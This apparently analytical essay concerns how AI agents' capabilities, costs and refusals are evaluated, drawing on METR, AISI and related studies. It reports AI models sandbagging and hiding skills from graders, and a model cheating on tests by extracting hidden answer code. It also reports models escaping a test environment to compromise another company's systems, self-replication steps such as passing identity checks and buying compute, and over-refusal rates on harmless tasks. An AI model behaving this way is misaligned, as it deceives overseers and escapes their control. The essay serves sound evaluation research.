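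Training a model not to sandbag can work only if the model also sandbags during the training. Redwood describes a developer with ten dangerous tasks who puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the only test of collusion between models ends up in the test set, training never penalises a model that sandbags only on collusion. A model may also recognise that it didn't write the human demonstrations it is learning from. It could then imitate them well during training and underperform when it generates its own text. Developers can make this harder by splicing passages of human writing into the model's output at irregular points.

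The people or programs that assign rewards also have to recognise poor work. When people grade a model, it can hold back any skill they can't judge. When they write demonstrations for it, the model learns to do the job their way, which may not be its best way. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse. People can spend a week judging or constructing an action that takes an agent five minutes, which gives them some advantage.

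Trial-and-error training can also fail through exploration hacking, in which the model never tries its best strategy and so never receives the reward that would reinforce it. Overseers can suggest strategies and check that the model carries them out, but this only works for strategies they can think of. Redwood also discusses gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with the training process itself, but thinks this would require highly advanced abilities and worries more about ordinary training failures.

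Developers can test their elicitation methods on models built to underperform. For example, they might train a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a password, then check whether the methods recover the hidden skill without the password. Success is encouraging, but a model that started sandbagging on its own might do so by a different mechanism. The test also works only for skills the developers already know the model has.

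Training-based elicitation is fairly good evidence against sandbagging on forged delivery notes, because the evaluators can produce hundreds of similar tasks and an auditor can tell good forgeries from bad ones. It is poor evidence about skills nobody can demonstrate or grade. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar distinction for hacking, where developers can train a model on known kinds of security flaw but have no examples of undiscovered kinds.

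### Upper bounds and whom they apply to

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a system can do. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance, and better tools or further training may later let the model succeed where it failed. A model may also pick up missing skills from the material it is working with, so one that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might still learn enough to complete it.

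Many decisions, though, require a bound only on what a particular actor could get a model to do with a set amount of effort in a set period, rather than on everything the model could ever do. For example, the company might need to know only that no employee, working through the ordinary interface for up to 40 hours, could get a convincing forgery more than one time in ten before the next change of model. Evaluators can support this claim by showing that they still fail after working for longer than 40 hours with better tools than any employee has.

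Redwood takes this approach. It limits its argument to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and recommends repeating the evaluation as prompting and training methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond if the results get worse. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can keep improving it indefinitely. Redwood concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community.

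Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They agree that evaluators could in principle bound misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, but they doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. Evaluators might outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state's specialists, whose abilities are secret. A thief who copied the weights could also fine-tune the model, so evaluators would lose an advantage their argument may depend on. The credibility of an upper bound on misuse therefore depends partly on computer security, which the evaluation doesn't measure.

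I find the reply persuasive when the actor is an employee with ordinary access to a closed model, but much less so when the actor is the model itself. Comparing the evaluators' skills with an attacker's doesn't help if the model could use abilities that no human knows how to elicit. The evaluators then have to rely on the arguments about sandbagging, which are weakest for skills that people can't judge.

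### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is a common measure of an agent's capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Because the horizon is based on human completion times, an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

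METR's version 1.1 uses 228 software tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR combined the times of the successful ones. For 29 per cent of the tasks there were no valid measurements, so METR used an expert's figure. A program scores the AI's attempts, and a statistical model then estimates how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original model, the probability $p(t)$ of completing a task that takes a person time *t* follows this equation:

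$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here α reflects the AI's ability, and β how quickly its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon at any success rate is the value of *t* at which the curve reaches that rate. At 50 per cent the left side is zero, and at 80 per cent it is log 4, or about 1.39. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore:

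$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = 2^{(\log 4)/\beta}$$

If β is 0.6 (again an invented value), the ratio is about 5, so an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour and a 99 per cent horizon of a minute and a half. A company that can't tolerate many mistakes should look at the horizons for higher success rates. For somebody worried about misuse, 80 per cent would be too high a standard, since an attacker may be satisfied with one success in ten.

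Evaluators have used time horizons to support claims of low risk. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend, and METR judged that the improvement over GPT-5 carried a low risk of the model automating AI research, or escaping human control and copying itself.

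The estimates depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AIs, so improving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

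METR's tasks are also suited to automatic scoring, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October on its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them.

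Naam, a critic of AI forecasts, calculates from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. That adjustment is sensible, because such failures reveal little about skill, but its size is uncertain. Compared with a benchmark, results from real work are better evidence of what agents get done in a company but worse evidence of what they are unable to do.

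*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. Both results are evidence of a real limit on the models' judgement, though any failure may partly reflect how the evaluators set up the work.

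### A model that broke the rules of the test

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June 2026 showed that a time horizon can depend more on how the runs are scored than on the runs themselves. METR found that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

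METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a 50 per cent time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR didn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

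Each scoring rule mixes skill with rule-keeping differently. Counting cheating as failure may understate the skill of a model that took a shortcut but could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding an answer in a hidden file that would not exist in a real job. Discarding runs with cheating resembles Harding and Sharadin's advice to count only genuine attempts, and in principle it is the best way to isolate skill, but here it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

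Cheating is also evidence of skill, since the agent has to find a flaw in the test environment. An agent that finds a way round the company's payment checks may be no better at accounting than one that doesn't, but it can bring about more outcomes. A measure of effective power should count this extra ability separately from how well the agent does its assigned job. Fixing the flaws and rerunning the tasks would help, because only honest solutions could then succeed. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so evaluators could vary those too.

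METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the trend continuing and on those scores being less distorted than METR's own.

### Recent claims of inability

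AI developers usually express inability claims by saying that a model falls below a threshold in their safety policies. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but stated that none reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI later decided that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol didn't. The July claim may well have been correct, but it applied only to the GPT-5.6 models, not to later ones.

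OpenAI also placed both GPT-6.2 models at High, the level below Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities. The commentator thezvi notes that scores on the High-level biological tests fell slightly, and worries about evaluation awareness and sandbagging. A small fall could equally be due to chance. He thinks the models probably don't deserve the Critical label, but he isn't confident.

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In an outside evaluation of the same model, METR (2026) studied whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, so the evaluation doesn't test the CB-2 finding. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It said its work wasn't meant to verify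 any particular threshold.

METR re-examined the acceleration in an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

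The speed-up came from unreleased models that Anthropic used internally, so a finding that a public model lacks some ability may not hold for its developer's best agents. Outsiders also have limited means of checking. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

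## Compute, money and other resource costs

The purchasing agent that ran out of tokens halfway through two years of delivery notes might have finished with a larger allowance. Its chance of finishing depends on how its success rate grows with spending, and the price affects whether anyone would pay for the attempt. Some jobs also require resources other than tokens, such as a bank account or a person's signature.

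### How an agent spends its tokens

At each step, an agent's model reads the instructions and the record of the work so far, then writes reasoning and a tool call. The tool's result joins the record, and the model rereads everything at the next step. A long run therefore involves far more reading than writing. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge less when the model rereads it.

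*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents at list prices for the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached text accounted for 90 per cent of the tokens but 27 per cent of the cost, while the model's output accounted for less than 4 per cent of the tokens and 54 per cent of the cost. Two runs of ten million tokens can therefore cost quite different amounts, even with the same model. The distinction matters less for studying how success grows with spending. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached tokens in full, on the grounds that leaving them out would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

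An agent can spend a budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. With ten million tokens, the purchasing agent could work through the delivery notes once, or make ten separate attempts with a million tokens each. A long attempt gives the agent room to notice a wrong total and go back. Separate attempts help when an early mistake would spoil the rest of the work, and they can run at the same time, but somebody then has to work out which of the ten answers is right.

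### Capability curves

A capability curve plots an agent's success rate against its budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has plotted such curves over a wide range of budgets. Its *More compute, more capability* summarises the work, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiments in detail.

They build a whole curve from runs at a single large budget. Let $s_i$ be the best score that run *i* achieves, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. The run counts as zero at any budget below $\kappa_i$ and as $s_i$ from there on. Averaging over *N* runs gives the curve:

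$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if the run reached its score within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise. A conventional benchmark score is the height of the curve at one value of *t*. If the curve is still rising there, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do with more tokens.

The method saves a lot of money because the evaluators don't have to rerun every task at every budget. It assumes that an agent with a small budget would work exactly as an agent with a large one does at the start of its run, but an agent that knows its budget is small might take more shortcuts. The curve also can't fall, because the evaluators score each run by its best answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer instead, success rates dropped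 on most benchmarks.

To decide whether a curve has flattened, they compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in budget. They count a gain under one percentage point as weak remaining growth, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

### What AISI found

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model tried each task five times in each of two settings. In one setting the model was told whether its submitted answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. In both settings it could revise and resubmit up to 999 times, and when its context grew too long it replaced the earlier part with a summary. A separate judge model ended a run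 once the tested model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The researchers also used AISI's existing results on hacking. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens each, and five had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, with up to 100 million.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8 per cent of the narrow cyber tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more, some of them only near 50 million. The suite had 71 tasks, so that is about six tasks, too few for the exact percentage to mean much. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so equal gains required more and more tokens.

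The other benchmarks gave mixed results. The table shows the average gain in percentage points when McFadyen and colleagues increased the budget from what evaluators typically use to a much larger one. The last two columns compare one run using the whole tested budget with ten runs that split it, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain | One run | Ten runs |
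|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

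Evaluators already allow millions of tokens on the two software benchmarks, so tokens may still be important for software even though adding more produced only small gains. AISI's summary, which starts from one million tokens, reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two benchmarks by ten million. The FrontierMath result is less secure than it looks because it is based on only twelve problems.

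On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak. That would fit HealthBench, where a model writes medical advice and gets no feedback on whether the patient improved. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and say the plateau may come partly from their agent software or from the model that graded the answers.

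Ten short runs did far better on HealthBench than one long run. In this comparison, the researchers counted an answer as successful if it scored above the median, and a set of ten needed only one such answer. A patient given ten pieces of advice doesn't know which one the graders would have preferred, so parallel attempts mainly help users who can recognise a good answer.

Splitting the budget across several runs was much less useful where the agent had to work through files and tools. On the two software benchmarks and FrontierMath, ten short runs did better than one long run only near the largest budgets, presumably because shorter runs ended before making much progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

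Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite. So better overall performance doesn't guarantee improvement on the particular job a company cares about.

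Using more tokens does not always make up for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing the physical layout of analogue circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each one it took the cheapest successful run by any agent. The relationship was roughly a power law, where *t* is the human time and *k* a constant:

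$$\text{tokens needed} \approx k\,t^{\gamma}, \qquad 0.7 \lesssim \gamma \lesssim 1.0$$

If the number of tokens needed scales with task length with an exponent of 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, while an exponent of 0.7 means it needs about five times as many. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

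AISI illustrates the law by saying that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions. These round numbers rise too fast for the law's exponent. With an exponent of at most 1, an hour-long task takes at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and the increase from thousands to millions is usually larger than that. The law is better for comparing tasks of similar length than for using a one-minute task to estimate the tokens a week's work would take. Tasks that no agent solved have no minimum token count for success, which may also make long tasks appear to take fewer tokens than they do. AISI says the full analysis is forthcoming.

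Token budgets also affect time horizons. At the current frontier, AISI estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the 80 per cent horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is partly an extrapolation. AISI noted in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours.

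If a shortage of tokens had been the only cause of the 2-hour limit, a budget 20 times as large should have let the agents take on tasks 20 to 72 times as long, given an exponent between 1.0 and 0.7. The horizon grew about sevenfold, which suggests that at the larger budget the agents were also limited by skill. The comparison is rough because the exponent comes from the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the horizon is based on an 80 per cent success rate.

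The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A slope 60 per cent steeper would shorten that to about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. An evaluator who never raises the budget would underestimate both what agents can do today and how quickly they are improving.

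### From a curve to a cost

A capability curve shows what an agent can do if somebody pays. To find out whether a particular person could afford it, we need the price of an attempt as well. Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt with a spending cap *b* costs $c(b)$ on average and succeeds with probability $p(b)$, the expected cost per success is:

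$$C(b) = \frac{c(b)}{p(b)}$$

Suppose the company wants its agent to reconcile a disputed supplier account, every attempt uses its full cap, and attempts are independent. The numbers below are invented.

| Cap per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success | Chance of at least one success with $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1% | $200 | 63% |
| $10 | 25% | $40 | 99.7% |
| $40 | 40% | $100 | 92% |

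As the budget per run increases, the cost per success falls and then rises. At $2 the agent nearly always stops too soon, while at $40 the extra money mostly extends runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the same dip on their own difficult cyber tasks, and recommend looking for it to avoid overestimating the cost of a success.

Someone whose budget covers the expected cost per success may still fail. In the first row the expected cost is $200, but a person with $200 would fail on every attempt 37 per cent of the time. Someone with $20 has a 44 per cent chance of success at the $10 cap and can't afford a single attempt at the $40 cap.

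Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so retrying a hard account may also help less than the table implies. Paying a clerk $15 to check each result would raise the cost per success at the $2 cap from $200 to $1,700, while at the $10 cap it would rise only to $100.

Individual runs are inexpensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several repeats. Token prices in these tests would rarely have been much of an obstacle for someone who wanted only one task done.

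Better agent software can lower the cost without any change to the model. AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an improved setup that reached a 25 per cent success rate on cyber tasks with about 13 per cent of the tokens AISI's ordinary setup needed. A cost estimate made with mediocre software will be too high for anyone with better software.

### When falling prices bring a task within reach

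Cost per success depends on the price of a token, the number of tokens in an attempt, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. A change in any one of these can make a task affordable. Their combined effect is easy to project if we assume that cost per success falls at a steady rate.

Take a task that costs $5,000 per success today and a person who can spend $200. The price has to fall by a factor of 25. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is:

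$$T = \frac{\log(5000/200)}{\log r}$$

*T* is 2 years for a fivefold annual fall and 1.4 years for a tenfold fall. The difference is only about seven months, so the projection would be quite robust if the true rate lay somewhere in that range.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, based on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the tokens a model used on a benchmark by their price. The estimate covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a sensible buyer would choose among those. Epoch AI has a similar estimate and gives an example. Reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with one model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The cost fell threefold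 in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale drawn from many benchmarks to estimate how the price of a token changed for models of equal capability between January 2025 and July 2026. His main estimate is that it fell by about 40 per cent a year (0.51 in logarithms). Token prices hardly changed when capability was not held equal, and nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

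The following table applies each estimate to the $5,000 task. Gundlach and colleagues give 90 per cent intervals and Zhu a 95 per cent interval.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Years until $200 | Range in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 5.3-fold | 1.9 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software tasks | 4.7-fold | 2.1 | 0.9 to never |
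| Zhu, price per token | 1.7-fold | 6.3 | 3.6 to 29 |

The two studies measure different things, which explains some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues assume a buyer who picks the cheapest way to reach a given score and benefits if a new model needs fewer tokens. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value, and leaves out the number of tokens per task. He tried to include it, but the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and he concludes that the data don't establish a decline in cost per completed task. The data don't rule one out either. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's series covers only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

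The studies of the cheapest route give a better estimate for somebody with $200 who is free to shop around, but they have weaknesses too. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the software benchmark most resembles an agent's work, but it has only 13 observations, and the interval for its annual price change runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise. Prices may also fall in steps. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models arrived, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. A smooth curve fitted to such data is a poor guide to prices over the next twelve months.

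Zhu also found that six of the ten benchmarks he relied on most behaved differently for models released in different years, which could happen if newer models had seen the questions during training. Leaked questions would make cheap new models look more capable than they are. Under some of his methods, excluding those six benchmarks reduced the annual decline by more than half. Epoch AI reported much steeper declines for individual benchmark milestones, between 9- and 900-fold a year, but it measured price per token, which doesn't account for newer models using more tokens.

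It seems reasonable to treat 1.4 to 2 years as an early estimate for the $5,000 task and to plan for the possibility that it takes much longer. An overseer who relies on the cost barrier has to worry mainly about the early date, while someone budgeting for a useful service has more reason to worry about a delay.

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even though the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance is falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on their benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. A new capability may therefore first appear at a price that only a large company or a government will pay. Those who can afford it will have a head start, and price trends give a rough idea of how long it will last.

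### Accounts, materials and people

Money helps an agent only if it can spend it. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to rent a server to process scanned delivery notes. It needs an account with a cloud provider and a working means of payment, and it may have to pass a know-your-customer check, in which a business verifies who its client is. If the agent lacks any of these, more tokens won't complete the purchase, unless it can use them to obtain what is missing, for instance by asking a colleague to open the account. (A spending limit set by the company is a matter of permission, even if the agent experiences it as a shortage of money.)

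*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares such resources to the rungs of a ladder. Everyone starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials, staff or legal authority, and AI adds some of the others. A model can write propaganda but doesn't provide an audience that trusts the author, and it can explain uranium enrichment but doesn't provide centrifuges. The same agent may therefore make little difference to a novice but a large one to an organization that already owns a laboratory.

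CSIS cites evidence that AI can help people plan laboratory work without measurably helping them finish it. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus experiment, compared with people using only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. Lack of practical skill may have been as much of a barrier as lack of materials. AISI's report is more positive about AI's help in the laboratory, and describes novices succeeding at hard tasks with a language model. However, novices in an organised study presumably didn't have to find their own equipment and supplies, so their success is weak evidence about how hard those are to get.

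As part of its work on self-replication, AISI has directly tested whether agents can acquire resources. An AI system that tried to copy itself across the internet would need to obtain its own weights, find computers to run on, install itself there and keep its access. AISI's RepliBench divides this process into 20 evaluations in controlled environments, including passing know-your-customer checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider.

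In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on the 11 evaluations that AISI has tracked since then. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that progress was uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep access to them.

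An agent that averages 60 per cent over separate tests may complete the whole sequence much less often. Suppose its chances of success at four successive stages were 90, 90, 40 and 30 per cent (invented values). If the stages were independent and it had one try at each, it would complete all four about 10 per cent of the time. Perfecting the first two stages would increase that only to 12 per cent, whereas raising the last two to 80 per cent each would increase it to 52 per cent. Improvement at installing and keeping access would therefore be more worrying than further improvement at shopping.

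The tests are also simpler than real conditions, where a provider may notice an odd customer and close the account. AISI judged in 2025 that the models of the time were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, and added that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could do so or that it would try without a prompt. Those models are now more than a year old, which is a long time at the pace of progress AISI reports.

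Agents may also get resources without paying for them. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment, gained internet access and compromised systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. The models didn't need an account or a means of payment for those systems, so the price of renting similar machines would not have indicated what the models could reach.

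## Refusals by the model and filters around it

Suppose a fraudster takes over an employee's account and asks the purchasing agent to pay $6,000 to a supplier that doesn't exist. The agent is capable of making the payment, the bank accepts orders of that size, and the job is well within the budget, so only a refusal or a filter can stop the payment.

The model may decline before it does anything. It may also start the job, find that a supplier's address is an empty lot, and stop, which prevents the loss only if it hasn't already sent the payment. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, or block the payment order the model issues. A filter can also pass the request to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer but without the stronger model's skill. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 automatically did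 this with certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, handing them to Claude Opus 4.8.

A developer can replace a filter overnight without touching the model, whereas changing what the model refuses usually takes more training.

### Measuring refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful tasks an agent declines, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate tasks it declines. Evaluators need both, because an agent that refuses everything declines 100% of harmful tasks but is useless for legitimate ones.

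Neither rate shows how much damage an agent did before it stopped. For this, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, use a harm progression score. Let $h_k$ be 1 if step *k* of a task is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $e_k$ be 1 if the agent carried out that step. The score for a task with *N* steps is:

$$\text{HPS} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k h_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} h_k}$$

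Suppose the fraud has three harmful steps: creating a false supplier record, approving its invoice and sending the payment. An agent that stops after creating the record scores 1/3. The score gives every harmful step the same weight, although the company can delete a false record in a minute and may never recover the payment. If some actions are irreversible, evaluators should also report whether the agent took them.

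### Declining at the start and stopping midway

Ma and colleagues tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The harmful tasks varied in how many tool calls they needed and in how obvious their purpose was from the request. The agents chose from 53 general-purpose tools, such as web search, and the researchers simulated the tools' results. The first two columns of the table give percentages of the harmful tasks, and the third gives percentages of the harmless ones.

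| Model | Refused before starting | Stopped midway | Wrongly refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 38.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 72.3% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.9% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 26.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.69 |
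| Qwen3-32B | 15.2% | 0.8% | 19.0% | 0.79 |

Six of the eight models rarely refused a harmful task once they had started it, stopping midway in fewer than 6 per cent of the harmful tasks. GPT-5, by contrast, made three quarters of its refusals after its first reply, so a test that recorded only that reply would have missed them.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused about the same share of harmful tasks, 76 and 74 per cent, but GPT-5 did much less harm. Ma and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 checking the task as it goes along. That can't be the whole explanation if the harm score averages over all harmful tasks, including refused ones. In that case, GPT-5's average score on the 24 per cent of tasks it never refused was at most 0.58, while Qwen's average on the tasks it never refused could have been as high as 0.95. GPT-5 evidently left out many harmful steps even when it didn't refuse,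 either from caution or because it failed at them.

The models refused less often when the purpose of a request was better hidden. The number of steps in a task had no consistent effect on refusals, and some agents appeared to refuse longer tasks more often only because they couldn't complete them. When the researchers asked beforehand whether a task might be harmful, the models put the probability above 99 per cent, although the question itself directed them to look for harm.

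In a second setting, the researchers supplied the right tool for each step, so the agent only had to fill in the details. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 39 to 78 per cent. GPT-5-Mini's rose from 76 to 95 per cent, but its rate of wrongful refusals also rose, from 10 to 35 per cent. Ma and colleagues think that planning competes with safety, so agents that don't have to plan refuse more. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that offering a harmful tool at the right moment makes the purpose of the task obvious.

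The wrongful refusal rates are rough because the study used only 60 harmless tasks. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused none of them, but its true rate could still be nearly 5 per cent. At that rate, an agent processing 10,000 invoices for a company would wrongly refuse nearly 500. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table. For people who deploy agents, the study's lasting finding is that two models with the same refusal rate can differ widely in when they stop and how much harm they do first.

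### Refusals in chat and refusals with tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that a model's refusals in chat don't predict its refusals as an agent, which makes testing much harder. They tested eight models, whose weights anyone can download, on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tasks for testing agents. Each model received the same requests as ordinary chat, with instructions to behave like an agent, with tools visible but instructions to answer in prose, and with instructions to use the tools.

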